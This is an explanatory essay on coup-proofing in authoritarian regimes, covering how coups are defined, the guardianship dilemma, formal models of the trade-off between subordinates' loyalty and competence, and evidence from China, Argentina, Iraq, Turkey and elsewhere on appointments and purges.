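# Coup-Proofing: Choosing Subordinates for Loyalty and What It Costs in Competence

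## What coup-proofing is and what it is meant to prevent

Coup-proofing is the set of measures a ruler takes to make a coup harder to organise or less likely to succeed. He may put relatives in command of the units nearest the palace, keep a second army beside the regular one, or set several secret services to watch the officers and each other. The term comes from research on Arab governments. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, counts fifty-five attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Coups then became rarer, partly because men who had seized power this way had learned how to stop others from doing the same. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, finds similar measures outside the region, in Argentina under its military government and in the Soviet Union just before the German invasion.

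Rulers have good reason to fear coups. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites a count in which coups account for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. However, totals vary considerably between datasets and depend heavily on how the compilers define a coup.

### What counts as a coup

Most scholars now define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive, following Powell and Thyne (2011) in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne concede is somewhat arbitrary. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 held power for three days, so their coup counts as a failed one.

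A coup has to target the chief executive. When some Nepalese police revolted against their officers over bad rations, it was a mutiny because they never challenged the prime minister. Military pressure forced out President Frondizi's cabinet in Argentina in 1959, but that wasn't a coup either, because Frondizi stayed in office.

A coup's plotters also have to belong to the state. Mass protests drove South Korea's President Rhee to resign in 1960, but this was a popular revolt because nobody inside the government tried to seize power. Idi Amin's removal from Uganda in 1979 was a foreign invasion by Tanzania's army. A coup can still have foreign help, as in Iran in 1953, when the CIA played a large part but Iranians carried out the coup. The plotters also do not have to be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because he could not win over the army.

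A coup attempt must also be illegal. Elections, votes of no confidence and political pressure can all remove a ruler without a coup. A Thai general applied such pressure during the mass protests of 2008, when he advised the prime minister to step down. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers the constitution denies him. They also exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments have an incentive to invent them. For the same reason, a ruler's claim to have uncovered a conspiracy is poor evidence that there was one, which matters when reading the history of a purge.

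To prevent a coup, it matters more how coups work than where their legal boundaries lie. Quinlivan starts from Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État*, which describes a small group that infiltrates a critical part of the state and uses it to cut the government off from the rest. The group has to move fast and get everyone else to accept the new authorities before anyone can organise a response, but it doesn't have to defeat the whole army. In Quinlivan's account, coup-proofing consists of structures that keep small groups from using the state's machinery in this way.

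Coup plotters can come from different levels of the army. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, distinguish coups "from above", in which leading officers turn on the civilians and loyalists around the ruler, from coups "from below", which are staged by lower and middle ranks outside the political elite. Filling the top posts with relatives does little to prevent coups from below, which is one reason why careful appointments are seldom enough.

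### The guardianship dilemma

Coup-proofing addresses a problem that every ruler faces, elected or not. A force strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to overthrow him. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, asked how civilian governments can have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it, yet subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. Other writers call this problem the guardianship dilemma. Machiavelli had already seen it in the mercenary captains of his day. A ruler could not trust an able captain, who would pursue his own greatness, while an incapable one "ruins you in the ordinary way".

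A government can avoid the danger of a military coup by having no army, as Costa Rica does, but most rulers need one. They either accept the danger or look for ways to reduce it, and most of the research is about those methods.

McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma, as people usually state it, is flawed. Their objection is that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. Suppose the general has military resources *m*, the ruler's own defences have strength 1, and an outside threat has strength *T*. If general and ruler are equally competent, the general's chance of beating the ruler is *m*/(*m*+1), and his chance of then beating the outside threat is *m*/(*m*+*T*). Ruling is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth *b*, defeat is worth nothing, and attempting a coup costs *c*. If he stays loyal he still has to beat the outside threat to keep *b*. A coup therefore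 pays only when

*m*/(*m*+*T*) × [*m*/(*m*+1) − *b*] > *c*.

For example, if *m* = 3, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.1, the left side is about 0.26 when the threat is weak (*T* = 1), and the general rebels. When the threat is strong (*T* = 9), the left side falls below 0.09 and he stays loyal, because the prize is too hard to keep. By this logic, a grave threat lets the ruler arm his general more safely, which is the opposite of what the dilemma implies.

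A ruler again has to trade protection from enemies against the risk of a coup when his general knows more about the enemy than he does. If he expects a small threat, he builds a loyal army that is too weak if he is wrong. If he expects a large threat, he builds a stronger army, but still a weaker one than the threat requires because he fears a coup. He may then face a disloyal general if the threat turns out to be small.

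Talmadge is less hopeful. She argues that regimes almost always put protection against coups first, even with a serious enemy abroad, because a coup is over in hours and a ruler who misjudges it rarely gets another chance, while wars and insurgencies usually leave some time to adapt. Her view differs from McMahon and Slantchev's largely over timing. In their model, the outside enemy always arrives straight after the coup, so the general has to take it into account. An enemy who might attack in five years would restrain him much less.

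### Quinlivan's five measures

Quinlivan drew his list from three governments that had outlasted wars, defeats and unrest: Saudi Arabia under the Al Saud family, Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Syria under Hafez al-Asad. Each relied on special loyalties, a parallel military, overlapping security agencies, expertise in the regular army, and enough money to pay for these measures.

Special loyalties are those of family, sect and tribe. Saddam gave sensitive posts to relatives and to men from his home town of Tikrit, and Asad favoured fellow Alawites, a religious minority. Quinlivan's arithmetic shows that such groups are too small for a ruler to rely on them alone. Alawites made up about 12 per cent of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 about 11.4 per cent of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, there would be 13.7 of them per 1,000 Syrians. The United States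 has slightly more than 2 uniformed police per 1,000 people, while Northern Ireland during its conflict needed as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000. A minority the size of the Alawites can therefore just about police a country if nearly all its men serve, but it cannot also fill a large army. One division with 10,000 young soldiers requires a community of more than 70,000 people even if every man of the right age serves, and Saddam's own tribe was only about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis.

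The ruler has to arm people he does not trust, so he protects himself from them with a parallel force, an armed body outside the regular army's chain of command. This force only has to be able to engage disloyal units near the capital, not win a civil war. Saudi Arabia's National Guard, for example, draws on tribes that supported the kingdom's founder. Its main garrisons lie between the capital and the regular army, which the government stationed towards the borders.

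Several security agencies with overlapping duties watch the soldiers and one another. A single agency can itself threaten the ruler. In Iraq in June 1973, Nazim Kzar, then the ruling Baath Party's only security chief, nearly carried out a coup. Quinlivan likens Iraq's later system of several agencies to a market with many sellers of security and one buyer. Rivalry keeps the agencies active as well as loyal, which matters because a ruler can survive a passive army but not a passive secret police.

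Coup-proofing is expensive. Saudi Arabia and Iraq paid for it with oil revenue, which also funded subsidies for whole tribes and regions. Syria had less cash and rewarded key people by granting import licences and tolerating smuggling.

The remaining item is expertise. All three governments built cadet academies and staff colleges and let their officers learn the profession, so coup-proofing involves more than weakening one's own army. Rulers want competent soldiers to fight foreign enemies, and Quinlivan argues that competence also makes officers more cautious about attempting a coup. A trained officer assumes he will have to fight the parallel force and concludes that he needs several times its strength. He then has to bring more units into the plot and send more messages between them, which makes it more likely that somebody will reveal it. He will also want a detailed plan, which gives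 the secret police more time to discover the plot. The reasoning is plausible, but Quinlivan offers no case of officers who dropped a plot because their training led them to expect it to fail.

### Loyal to whom, and skilled at what

Quinlivan says these regimes raised expertise "in a strictly technical sense" while breaking down the army's corporate loyalty, meaning the officers' attachment to the army as an institution in its own right.

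Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to annul it. Three officers who looked equally loyal the day before the vote would decide on different grounds whether to obey. An officer loyal to the president as a person obeys, because he supports this leader whatever the order and whoever lawfully opposes him. An officer loyal to an institution, such as the constitution or the office of the presidency, refuses and recognizes the winner. An officer loyal to a cause, such as a revolution or a faith, considers which outcome serves it and may turn against the leader he had followed.

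Coup-proofing mostly seeks personal loyalty. Quinlivan describes tribal Saudis as bound to the ruling family itself, not to any "abstract notion of citizenship". Iraq's Baath Party in principle stood for a cause, but he quotes an observer who judged in 1978 that the Tikritis ruled through the party, not the other way round. Democracies depend on institutional loyalty, which passes to whoever lawfully holds office next. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, says their principal norm is that civilians "have the right to be wrong", meaning that officers should carry out a lawful policy even when they know better.

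Subordinates can also be loyal to someone other than the ruler. In Syria in 1984, the largest guard force in Damascus followed the president's brother, Rifaat, and the president had to bring in other troops to make it back down. Some apparent loyalty is calculation or fear. Iraq's secret policemen had taken part in so many of the regime's crimes that they could not expect to survive if they changed sides.

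Skill divides in a similar way, into technical skill and independent judgment. Technical skill is the ability to do a set task well, such as laying a gun or moving a brigade by road. Independent judgment is the ability to decide what the task should be when orders have not foreseen the situation, and to tell a superior that his plan is bad. A staff college can teach technical skill to an officer whose ruler forbids him to exercise independent judgment. In the war that Iraq began against Iran in 1980, Iraq's leadership even fixed the size of individual trenches, according to Bharadvaj and Woods (2022), in *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them*. An officer under such orders may have the technical skill to site a trench but little room to use his own judgment.

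### Talmadge's four practices

Quinlivan's list describes how a regime arranges its forces. It is less useful for looking inside an army and asking how well the army is likely to fight. For that, Talmadge compares armies by promotion, training, command and the handling of information. She applied the scheme at length in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), to North and South Vietnam and to Iran and Iraq. With imaginary officers, the two forms of each practice look like this:

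| Practice | An army organised to fight | A coup-proofed army |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | A colonel whose regiment excels in exercises gets a brigade. | The ruler retires the colonel because his troops admire him, and gives the brigade to a cousin. |
| Training | Tanks, infantry and artillery practise together with live ammunition. | The ruler bans live fire and lets only small units exercise, well away from the capital. |
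| Command | A battalion commander sees a gap in the enemy line and sends his men through it. | He has to ask headquarters first, and he met his men only last month. |
| Information | Neighbouring units share what they see, and bad news travels upward. | Officers avoid their neighbours, since talk looks like plotting, and report what superiors want to hear. |

In every row of the table, the ruler is guarding against an ability that is useful both for fighting a war and for staging a coup. Officers who can improvise together against an enemy could use the same skill to overthrow the ruler. A large exercise gives them a pretext to move tanks and ammunition to where a coup would need them.

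Talmadge directly contradicts Quinlivan on training. She argues that regimes that fear coups hold back military expertise because it makes the army dangerous to them. The distinction between skill and judgment resolves only part of the disagreement. An officer can learn in a classroom how much force a coup would take without ever commanding troops who have practised moving together, and a ruler might well allow the classroom and forbid the exercise. But both use Saddam's Iraq as an example, Quinlivan for its schools and Talmadge for its restrictions, and they still disagree about whether expertise makes an officer more afraid to attempt a coup or better at carrying one out. If Talmadge is right, coup-proofing reduces an army's fighting power more than Quinlivan's list suggests.

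Her two forms are ideal types. She puts North Vietnam, Israel and the United States close to the fighting form. She puts Iraq under much of Saddam's rule, Argentina from 1976 to 1983 and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941 close to the coup-prevention form. A regime is most likely to choose coup prevention where political institutions are weak, as under one-man or military rule, and where soldiers and rulers have a history of conflict. Poor training alone is not a sign of coup-proofing, because realistic training costs money and a state with peaceful neighbours and no plans to take their territory has little reason to pay for it.

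## Why a ruler may prefer a less able subordinate

When a ruler promotes his cousin over an admired colonel, the cousin may be loyal partly because he is less able. The economists Egorov and Sonin (2011) proposed this explanation in *Dictators and their Viziers*. The more usual one is that the ruler wants a man he can trust and tolerates the cousin's shortcomings. A vizier was the chief minister of a Muslim ruler, but here the word means any close adviser who is supposed to warn the ruler of danger. Egorov and Sonin argue that an able vizier is better at judging which plots will succeed, so an enemy can win him over with a smaller bribe, even if he likes the ruler at least as much as a less able man would.

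### The vizier's choice

In simplified form, the game between the ruler, the vizier and an enemy runs as follows.

1. The ruler picks a vizier of ability *θ*, somewhere between 0 and 1, and promises him pay *w* for loyal service.
2. An enemy prepares to strike. With probability *q* he is strong, and will overthrow the ruler unless the ruler takes precautions costing *C*. Otherwise he is weak and will fail whatever the ruler does.
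3. The vizier investigates. He always notices a strong enemy. He recognises a weak one with probability *θ*, and otherwise mistakes him for a strong one.
4. The enemy offers the vizier a bribe *B* to report that all is well. He can pay it only if he takes power.
5. The vizier reports and the ruler acts on the report. If the ruler survives, he pays *w* to a loyal vizier and nothing to one who betrayed him.

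Ability here means only how well a vizier avoids false alarms, and even a less able vizier never misses a real danger. The vizier lies because an enemy pays him to, whereas subordinates in Canice Prendergast's model of yes-men lie because their superior rewards agreement.

A vizier who sees no danger has nothing to sell, since the enemy is certainly weak. One who sees danger has to ask how likely it is to be real. Strong enemies account for *q* of all cases and false alarms for (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*), so the chance that the danger is real is

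*p* = *q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*)].

If he warns the ruler, he gets *w* for certain. If he lies, he gets *B* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. He therefore stays loyal as long as *pB* is no more than *w*, which is the same as

*B* ≤ *w*[1 + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)/*q*].

The right-hand side is the price of betrayal, the largest bribe that he will still refuse. With pay of 1 and a strong enemy one time in five, it comes out like this:

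| Ability *θ* | How often he sees danger | Chance that the danger is real | Price of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 33% | 3 |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 1 |

All three men have the same pay and the same greed. The vizier with no ability always sees danger, so he knows that a plot he joined would fail four times out of five, and he wants a large bribe to make up for those odds. The perfect judge sees danger only when the enemy is going to win, so any bribe bigger than his pay is enough.

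The gap between the three prices narrows as strong enemies become more common, because even a poor judge can then assume that a plot has a fair chance. If half of all enemies are strong, the prices are 2, 1.5 and 1.

### How much ability the ruler wants

The risk of betrayal alone would lead the ruler to hire an incompetent vizier, but he has to weigh that risk against the money he loses to false alarms. A loyal vizier of ability 0.5 causes him to take precautions 60 per cent of the time, though he needs them only 20 per cent of the time.

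Suppose that office is worth *Y* to the ruler, and that the bribe is equally likely to be any sum up to *A*, the most the enemy can afford. If the ruler sets pay and ability together, his best choice of ability is

*θ*\* = [1 − √(*qA*/*C*)] / (1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.2, *A* = 4, *C* = 2 and *Y* = 12, he picks a vizier of ability 0.46. If the enemy's purse grows to 6, he drops to 0.28, since larger bribes make a cheaply bought vizier more dangerous. If *q* rises to 0.3 instead, he drops to 0.32, because more of the alarms are now real and a poor judge wastes less. If precautions cost 3, he goes up to 0.60 to avoid paying for false alarms. (Ability falls with *q* in this way as long as *A* is at least as large as *C*.)

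These results hold only for a limited range of *q*. The formula for ability gives a negative value when *q* is greater than *C*/*A*, and the matching formula for pay gives a negative wage when *q* is less than 4*AC*/(*A* + *Y*)². A value of *q* can satisfy both limits only if *Y* is at least as large as *A*, that is, if office is worth at least as much to the ruler as the biggest bribe the enemy could offer. Against a richer enemy, the ruler either hires the least able vizier available or pays nothing for loyalty and accepts the risk of betrayal.

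The predictions about the enemy's wealth, the likelihood of danger and the cost of precautions hold only if the ruler has a lot to lose. The claim that a more able vizier is cheaper to bribe doesn't depend on this, because it follows from the loyalty condition, which doesn't include *A*, *C* or *Y*.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a January 2013 column in The Moscow Times, Sonin calls it a "toy model" and says such models are often no use for precise forecasts. He applies it loosely to Russian politics. Several ministers had publicly criticised the "anti-Magnitsky act", a law retaliating against American sanctions, while members of parliament kept quiet. Sonin argues that ministers have more responsibility, so the president cannot let them be as incompetent or as submissive as members of parliament. This fits the idea that a ruler accepts more ability where mistakes would hurt him more,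 although ministers might also have spoken up because the law made their own work harder.

### Punishment and who takes the job

Threatening to punish traitors makes less able viziers harder to tempt, but it has no effect on one who judges perfectly. If a vizier whose betrayal fails suffers a punishment worth −1 to him, and everything else is as in the table, the reward needed to make him betray the ruler rises from 5 to 9 for the vizier with no ability and from 3 to 5 for the middling one. It stays at 1 for the perfect judge, who never joins a plot that fails and so never expects to be punished. Egorov and Sonin point out that a personal dictator can punish only if he survives, because no court will carry out his threats once he is gone. A company's contracts, by contrast, can outlast the chief executive who signed them.

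Threats therefore work best on the men who were already hardest to bribe. They also discourage some candidates from applying, because in practice a ruler cannot always tell treason from an honest mistake and may punish a loyal subordinate. Suppose a post pays 10 and carries a one-in-ten risk of wrongful imprisonment. A man who is imprisoned loses his pay and suffers a further harm he values at 30, so the post is worth 9 − 3 = 6. A capable man who could earn 8 elsewhere stays away, while a less capable one who could earn 4 applies. If the ruler only dismissed the people he suspected, the post would be worth 9 and both men would want it.

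The terms of the job drive off the better candidates and leave the ruler to choose among the rest, which economists call negative selection. A ruler who fears betrayal may not mind, since he wants a mediocre vizier. But it hurts a ruler who has become secure and now wants good advice, because his reputation for harshness keeps able people away and he has to pay them more to come.

### Fear of what follows a fall

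Sonin also writes in the column that a leader favours loyalty more when he worries about what will happen to him after he leaves office. A ruler who expects a quiet retirement loses less by falling from power than one who expects to be tried and executed, so a safe succession lowers *Y*.

However, *Y* does not appear in the formula for ability. A ruler who can set pay freely responds to higher stakes by paying his vizier more, and keeps one of the same ability. Ability falls when pay is fixed, because the ruler can then get more loyalty only by accepting a less able vizier. If pay stays at 0.53, as in the first example, raising *Y* from 12 to 16 cuts the ability the ruler chooses from 0.46 to 0.26. The extent to which a secure succession improves the quality of advisers may therefore depend on whether the ruler has money to spare.

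In a later working paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) hold the vizier's pay fixed and let the stakes depend on the ruler's own conduct. In each period the ruler decides whether to repress the opposition. Repression makes challenges less frequent, but his reputation for it makes a successor fear what he would do if he returned to power. The successor is therefore more likely to repress him in turn. Because the ruler then has more to fear from losing office, he picks advisers who are more loyal but worse at judging when he is vulnerable, and he makes worse decisions as a result.

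Egorov and Sonin conclude that a dictator may start out surrounded by brilliant people and end up with mediocre ones, even if he is rational throughout. Their examples include Putin's invasion of Ukraine and the Argentine junta's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. These cases were chosen because they ended in disaster, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it. Egorov and Sonin also acknowledge a counterexample in Francisco Franco, who brought in technocrats in 1957–59, well into his rule. The technocrats' reforms laid the ground for Spain's economic boom.

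### Subordinates with somewhere else to go

Ability can also weaken loyalty in jobs that have nothing to do with detecting plots. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a dictator who decides whether to hire a subordinate who is good at such a job, for example running economic policy. The subordinate then chooses how loyal to be, which affects the dictator's chance of survival. If the dictator falls, his successor may hire a subordinate who is out of work.

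Zakharov shows that less competent subordinates are more loyal. A finance minister who can balance a budget has an outside option, something to fall back on if he leaves or the ruler goes, because any later government could use him. He therefore has less reason to take risks to keep this particular ruler in office than a minister who used to be the ruler's driver and whom nobody else would give a ministry.

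Dictators who care about economic performance therefore hire more competent subordinates and fall sooner. Zakharov also finds that dictators who give more weight to the future hire incompetents more often. They do so even though they plan to live off the economy for longer, because they also care more about staying in power, and a loyal incompetent improves their chances of that. So long tenures need not coincide with good economic results.

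The two theories differ in which jobs they cover. Egorov and Sonin's argument covers people who know how safe the ruler is, such as a chief of intelligence. Zakharov's covers anyone whose skills the next regime would want, so a ruler might distrust an excellent hydraulic engineer who has no access to secrets. Zakharov's argument also suggests that a ruler can make able people more loyal by making them unemployable elsewhere. The Iraqi secret policemen who had committed too many crimes to change sides had lost their outside option in this way.

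### Subordinates who could take over

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the vizier can help an enemy into power but cannot take power himself. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025) allows the subordinate to take power. It starts from the relational contract, an informal understanding that keeps an employee working when no court could enforce either side's promises. Economists who study such contracts take the roles of boss and employee as given. In a dictatorship, the employee may attempt a coup and become the boss, and then he needs a right-hand man of his own.

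An able agent brings the ruler more income from office, but he is also more likely to win a fight for power. In a later abstract in the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics' *Models of Autocracy* (2026), the same three economists add that he has more reason to start one. Someone who is good at his job will also be good at preventing coups once he is in charge, so he can expect to keep the power he seizes. McMahon and Slantchev's general held back from a coup because he would inherit the ruler's enemies, but a more competent general has less to fear from them.

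Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, describes three kinds of ruler that come out of the model, and names each after a historical case:

- Idi Amin had no regular right-hand man in his eight years in power and often served as his own defence minister. A ruler governs alone in this way when he is too incompetent to trust himself to win a contest, or when office brings in so much that anyone near it would be tempted.
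- Stalin relied on Vyacheslav Molotov, who was competent without being brilliant. Most rulers choose someone in this middle range. A weaker man would bring in too little, and a stronger one would cost too much to keep in his place.
- Kemal Atatürk worked for most of his fifteen years in power with İsmet İnönü, a gifted soldier and diplomat who later succeeded him. A very able ruler can afford an able deputy because he expects to beat him if it comes to a fight.

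Amin had reason to be wary. When Amin was a general, his predecessor, Milton Obote, came to fear him and demoted him, but Amin overthrew Obote anyway.

The theories differ on weak rulers. Egorov and Sonin expect a vulnerable ruler to hire someone mediocre, while Pantoja and colleagues expect an incompetent one to hire nobody. Both may be right, since a capable ruler can still be vulnerable if his enemies are strong. The historical cases cannot settle much, because Gehlbach gives one regime for each type and a ruler's competence is hard to judge separately from how his rule turned out. Atatürk, for example, may look supremely able partly because İnönü served him well and never turned on him.

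### The argument for hiring the best general

McMahon and Slantchev reject the trade-off between loyalty and competence. For the inequality in the previous section, they assumed that the general and the ruler were equally competent. In the full model, a general's strength is his competence multiplied by the resources he commands, and he has the same strength whether he fights the enemy or the ruler.

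Suppose the ruler dares to let his general have a strength of 8. He can give 8 units of resources to a general of ordinary competence, or 2 units to one who is four times as good. The two would do equally well against the enemy and be equally tempted to rebel. But the better general costs the ruler a quarter as much, because in this model he pays for soldiers and weapons but not for talent. The ruler should therefore always hire the most competent general he can find and keep him loyal by limiting his resources. He should also pick him from a privileged group, whose members already do well under the regime and gain less from a coup.

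They also criticise Egorov and Sonin's vizier model, in which the vizier's competence has no effect on the chance of beating the enemy. If an incompetent vizier made defeat more likely, hiring him to save on pay would be a poor bargain.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that Saddam Hussein's Iraq is not a counterexample, because Saddam thought the loyalists he chose were competent. According to a regime slogan, the good soldier was the good Baathist, and he seems to have believed it. Many of the loyalists who led the invasion of Iran in 1980 turned out to be bad commanders, and when the war proved him wrong, he replaced those who failed.

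If Saddam had tolerated able generals only because he needed them against Iran, he should have removed them when the war ended. The study traced the 27 men who had served under him in the high command in 1987 or 1988. By 1990 or 1991, 11 were in the same posts and 8 had been promoted. Two had retired, two had died, one in combat and one in an accident, and four had left no trace. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 19 of the 25 men not known to have died, or 76 per cent.

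McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence "only suggestive", and it is weaker than the percentage makes it look. By 1987 Saddam had had years to watch these generals and remove those he distrusted. His keeping able men he trusted is little evidence of what he would have done with an able man he didn't trust. Every promotion is also counted as a mark of confidence, although a ruler can promote a popular general to separate him from his troops.

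The theory assumes that a ruler can cancel out a subordinate's talent by withholding resources. That is plausible for a general whose power lies in tanks. It is much less so for an adviser whose talent is knowing when the ruler is in danger, because a ruler who withholds information from him also loses the warnings he was hired to give. The objection about competence also doesn't apply equally to every post, since a head of intelligence, for example, may never fight the enemy.

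McMahon and Slantchev also assume that competence does not affect how much a general knows about the threat. Yet in their account, coups happen because the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If abler generals are also better at judging the enemy, a ruler could narrow that gap by appointing a less able one. This would restore a reason to avoid able generals, similar to the one Egorov and Sonin give.

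Finally, the most competent general has to belong to the privileged group. McMahon and Slantchev think he usually will, since privilege tends to bring better schooling. But such a group can be as small as Saddam's own tribe, and an army that takes its commanders from so few families will often have to do without the country's best officer, even if the ruler never wanted a less able one.

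## Appointing, purging and rotating commanders

A ruler who worries about his commanders can decide whom to appoint, whom to remove and how long anyone stays in a post. Each decision hinders plotters and weakens the army in its own way. Researchers can trace these decisions through thousands of individual careers, which provide better evidence than the few regimes used to illustrate the models.

### Appointing relatives and old colleagues

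A ruler who gives a brigade to a cousin, a man of his own ethnic group or a former colleague hopes the tie will keep the commander loyal if someone plots a coup. Plotters need the brigade to join them or at least stay in its barracks, and the cousin can expect to lose his post under another ruler. A ruler can also put such men where he expects trouble. Research by Mai Hassan found that Kenyan presidents sent officers of their own ethnicity to regions where they planned to coerce their opponents. But the brigade goes without the commander it would have had on merit, and its other officers learn that good work may not get them promoted.

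Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, measured the value of personal ties to China's paramount leaders for officers in the People's Liberation Army. His main sample is 674 officers from 1978 to 2019 who had reached at least the level of deputy commander or deputy commissar of a military region. He counted an officer as tied to a leader if the two had earlier served in the same region while the future leader held a civilian post that dealt with the troops there.

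Such postings let a politician do the army favours. As governor of Fujian province in 2000, Xi Jinping promised military leaders that he would not cut the province's defence forces while his government halved its own workforce. He later ran neighbouring Zhejiang, where he regularly met the commanders of the Nanjing Military Region. Two of them, Cai Yingting and Qu Changde, were among the first six officers he promoted to full general once he led the army.

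Mattingly's regressions imply the following chances of a full seat on the party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 that helps decide who leads the country:

| Characteristic | Officers without it | Officers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Career tie to a paramount leader | 21% | 41% |
| College or military academy training | 16% | 29% |
| Combat experience after 1949 | 19% | 50% |

The advantages shrink to 15, 9 and 24 percentage points when he controls for age, background, decade and the other two characteristics. China's leaders therefore rewarded both ties and professional experience, and in ordinary years they could get one without giving up much of the other.

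The balance between loyalty and competence shifted when China's leaders felt threatened. Mattingly identifies two periods of domestic threat: 1986 to 1989, when there were student protests and leadership splits, and 2012, when the Politburo member Bo Xilai campaigned openly for power. During these periods, 39 per cent of the generals on the Central Committee had a tie to a paramount leader, compared with 21 per cent at other times. The foreign threat came in the late 1990s, when tension with the United States over Taiwan risked turning into war. Around the party congress of 1997, 23 per cent of the generals on the committee had fought against Vietnam, compared with 6 per cent at other times.

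Jetter and Swasito reran the analysis on Mattingly's data in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"* (2024) and reproduced all his main results. But the comparison rests on two domestic crises and one foreign one. Age may also explain part of the rise in combat veterans. The officers in Mattingly's full dataset became deputy commanders at 55 on average, so a man who was 37 when he fought in Vietnam in 1979 would have reached that level in 1997 even without a crisis over Taiwan.

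An officer's personal ties protect the ruler only if they are to the ruler himself. Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, a career link to a general on the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the army, strongly predicted promotion, according to the Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*. These links counted for much less under Xi.

### Why weak officers join the secret police

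Some mediocre men volunteer, so a ruler doesn't always have to look for them. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel studied Battalion 601, the army unit that ran much of the kidnapping, torture and killing under Argentina's last dictatorship. They compiled career data on all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army academy between 1947 and 1975, and found that 152 had served in the battalion.

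Argentina's army promoted officers largely on merit and forced out those it had repeatedly passed over. A cadet who graduated near the bottom of his class rarely got the advanced training that led to the top ranks, so he faced early retirement. Secret police work gave him a chance to show his commitment in a job that more successful officers had no reason to want. An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5 per cent chance of serving in the secret police battalion if he had graduated top of his class, and a 9 per cent chance if he had graduated bottom.

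Joining the battalion was risky, but it helped officers' careers. Scharpf and Gläßel matched its members with officers of similar class rank from the same year and found that the members stayed in the army 16 months longer on average and retired at higher ranks. Class rank made no significant difference to promotion inside the battalion, perhaps because superiors who were poor performers did not want brilliant rivals below them.

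These men were dependable because, as Zakharov argues, they had few alternatives. The junta could recruit them without weakening its whole army, since the better graduates stayed in regular units. However, more than nine in ten of the worst graduates never joined, and academy marks are a rough guide to who will make a good detective.

Stalin's secret police, the NKVD, may have drawn on similar people. Scharpf and Gläßel cite archival work by the historian Paul Gregory, in which many NKVD members appear poorly educated and less capable than other Soviet officials. This is weak evidence that Stalin wanted such people, because the revolution had brought many people with little schooling into government.

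### Purges and when rulers dare to carry them out

Appointments only affect vacant posts. In a purge, the ruler dismisses, demotes, jails or kills officers whose loyalty he doubts. A purged officer loses his troops and the favours he could hand out, and he no longer meets other commanders at work. If the ruler publicly brands him a traitor, his friends will avoid him too. Jail is the most common method, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, which draws on data from 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. A prisoner cannot easily plot revenge, as an exile might, and jailing him is less likely than killing him to provoke others in the regime.

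A leader who dismisses a commander risks a coup before the dismissal takes effect. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

One might expect rulers to purge when they are most afraid of a coup. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that they purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed. Suppose a group of officers has a chance *p*₁ of overthrowing the ruler now and expects a chance *p*₂ later. A purge of strength *c* cuts the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers will put up with it as long as waiting still leaves them at least as well off as striking now, which means that the ruler can go as far as

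*c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

If the officers have a 20 per cent chance of a successful coup today and expect a 50 per cent chance next year, the ruler can purge until next year's chance has fallen to 20 per cent (*c* = 1.5). If they have a 50 per cent chance today and expect it to fall, he cannot purge at all, because they have reason to strike even if he leaves them alone.

A successful coup creates this kind of opportunity for the leader it brings to power. It has just shown that enough armed men support him, so potential plotters will doubt that others would join a counter-coup. The effect fades as people become less sure who still backs him. Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She searched news reports for removals of officers who were popular rivals, critics of the leader's policy or suspected plotters, and found such removals in 320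 of 3,200 leader-years.

Leaders who came to power by coup were most likely to purge at the start of their rule. They purged significantly more than other leaders for about the first five years, and then the difference faded. Leaders who came to power in other ways purged least at the start, when they ran a higher risk of being overthrown. The pattern holds when Sudduth leaves out officers whom the new ruler removed for their links to the old government, so removing the old government's supporters isn't the only explanation. In Sudan, for instance, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had helped him take it.

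In a later article, *Double-Edged Swords*, Sudduth (2026) reports that a purge in the past three years makes a successful attempt to remove the leader nearly 13 per cent less likely. Purges may therefore be part of the reason coup leaders are safe in their early years, as well as a result of that safety.

A purge of senior commanders can also miss the officers who later stage a coup. Adnan Menderes, Turkey's prime minister from 1950, replaced the chief of the general staff, three of the four force commanders and other generals he distrusted. Mid-level officers overthrew him in 1960. Ülgül and Demir, in a history of coup-proofing in Turkey, argue that he had focused on the top ranks and so failed to see discontent further down.

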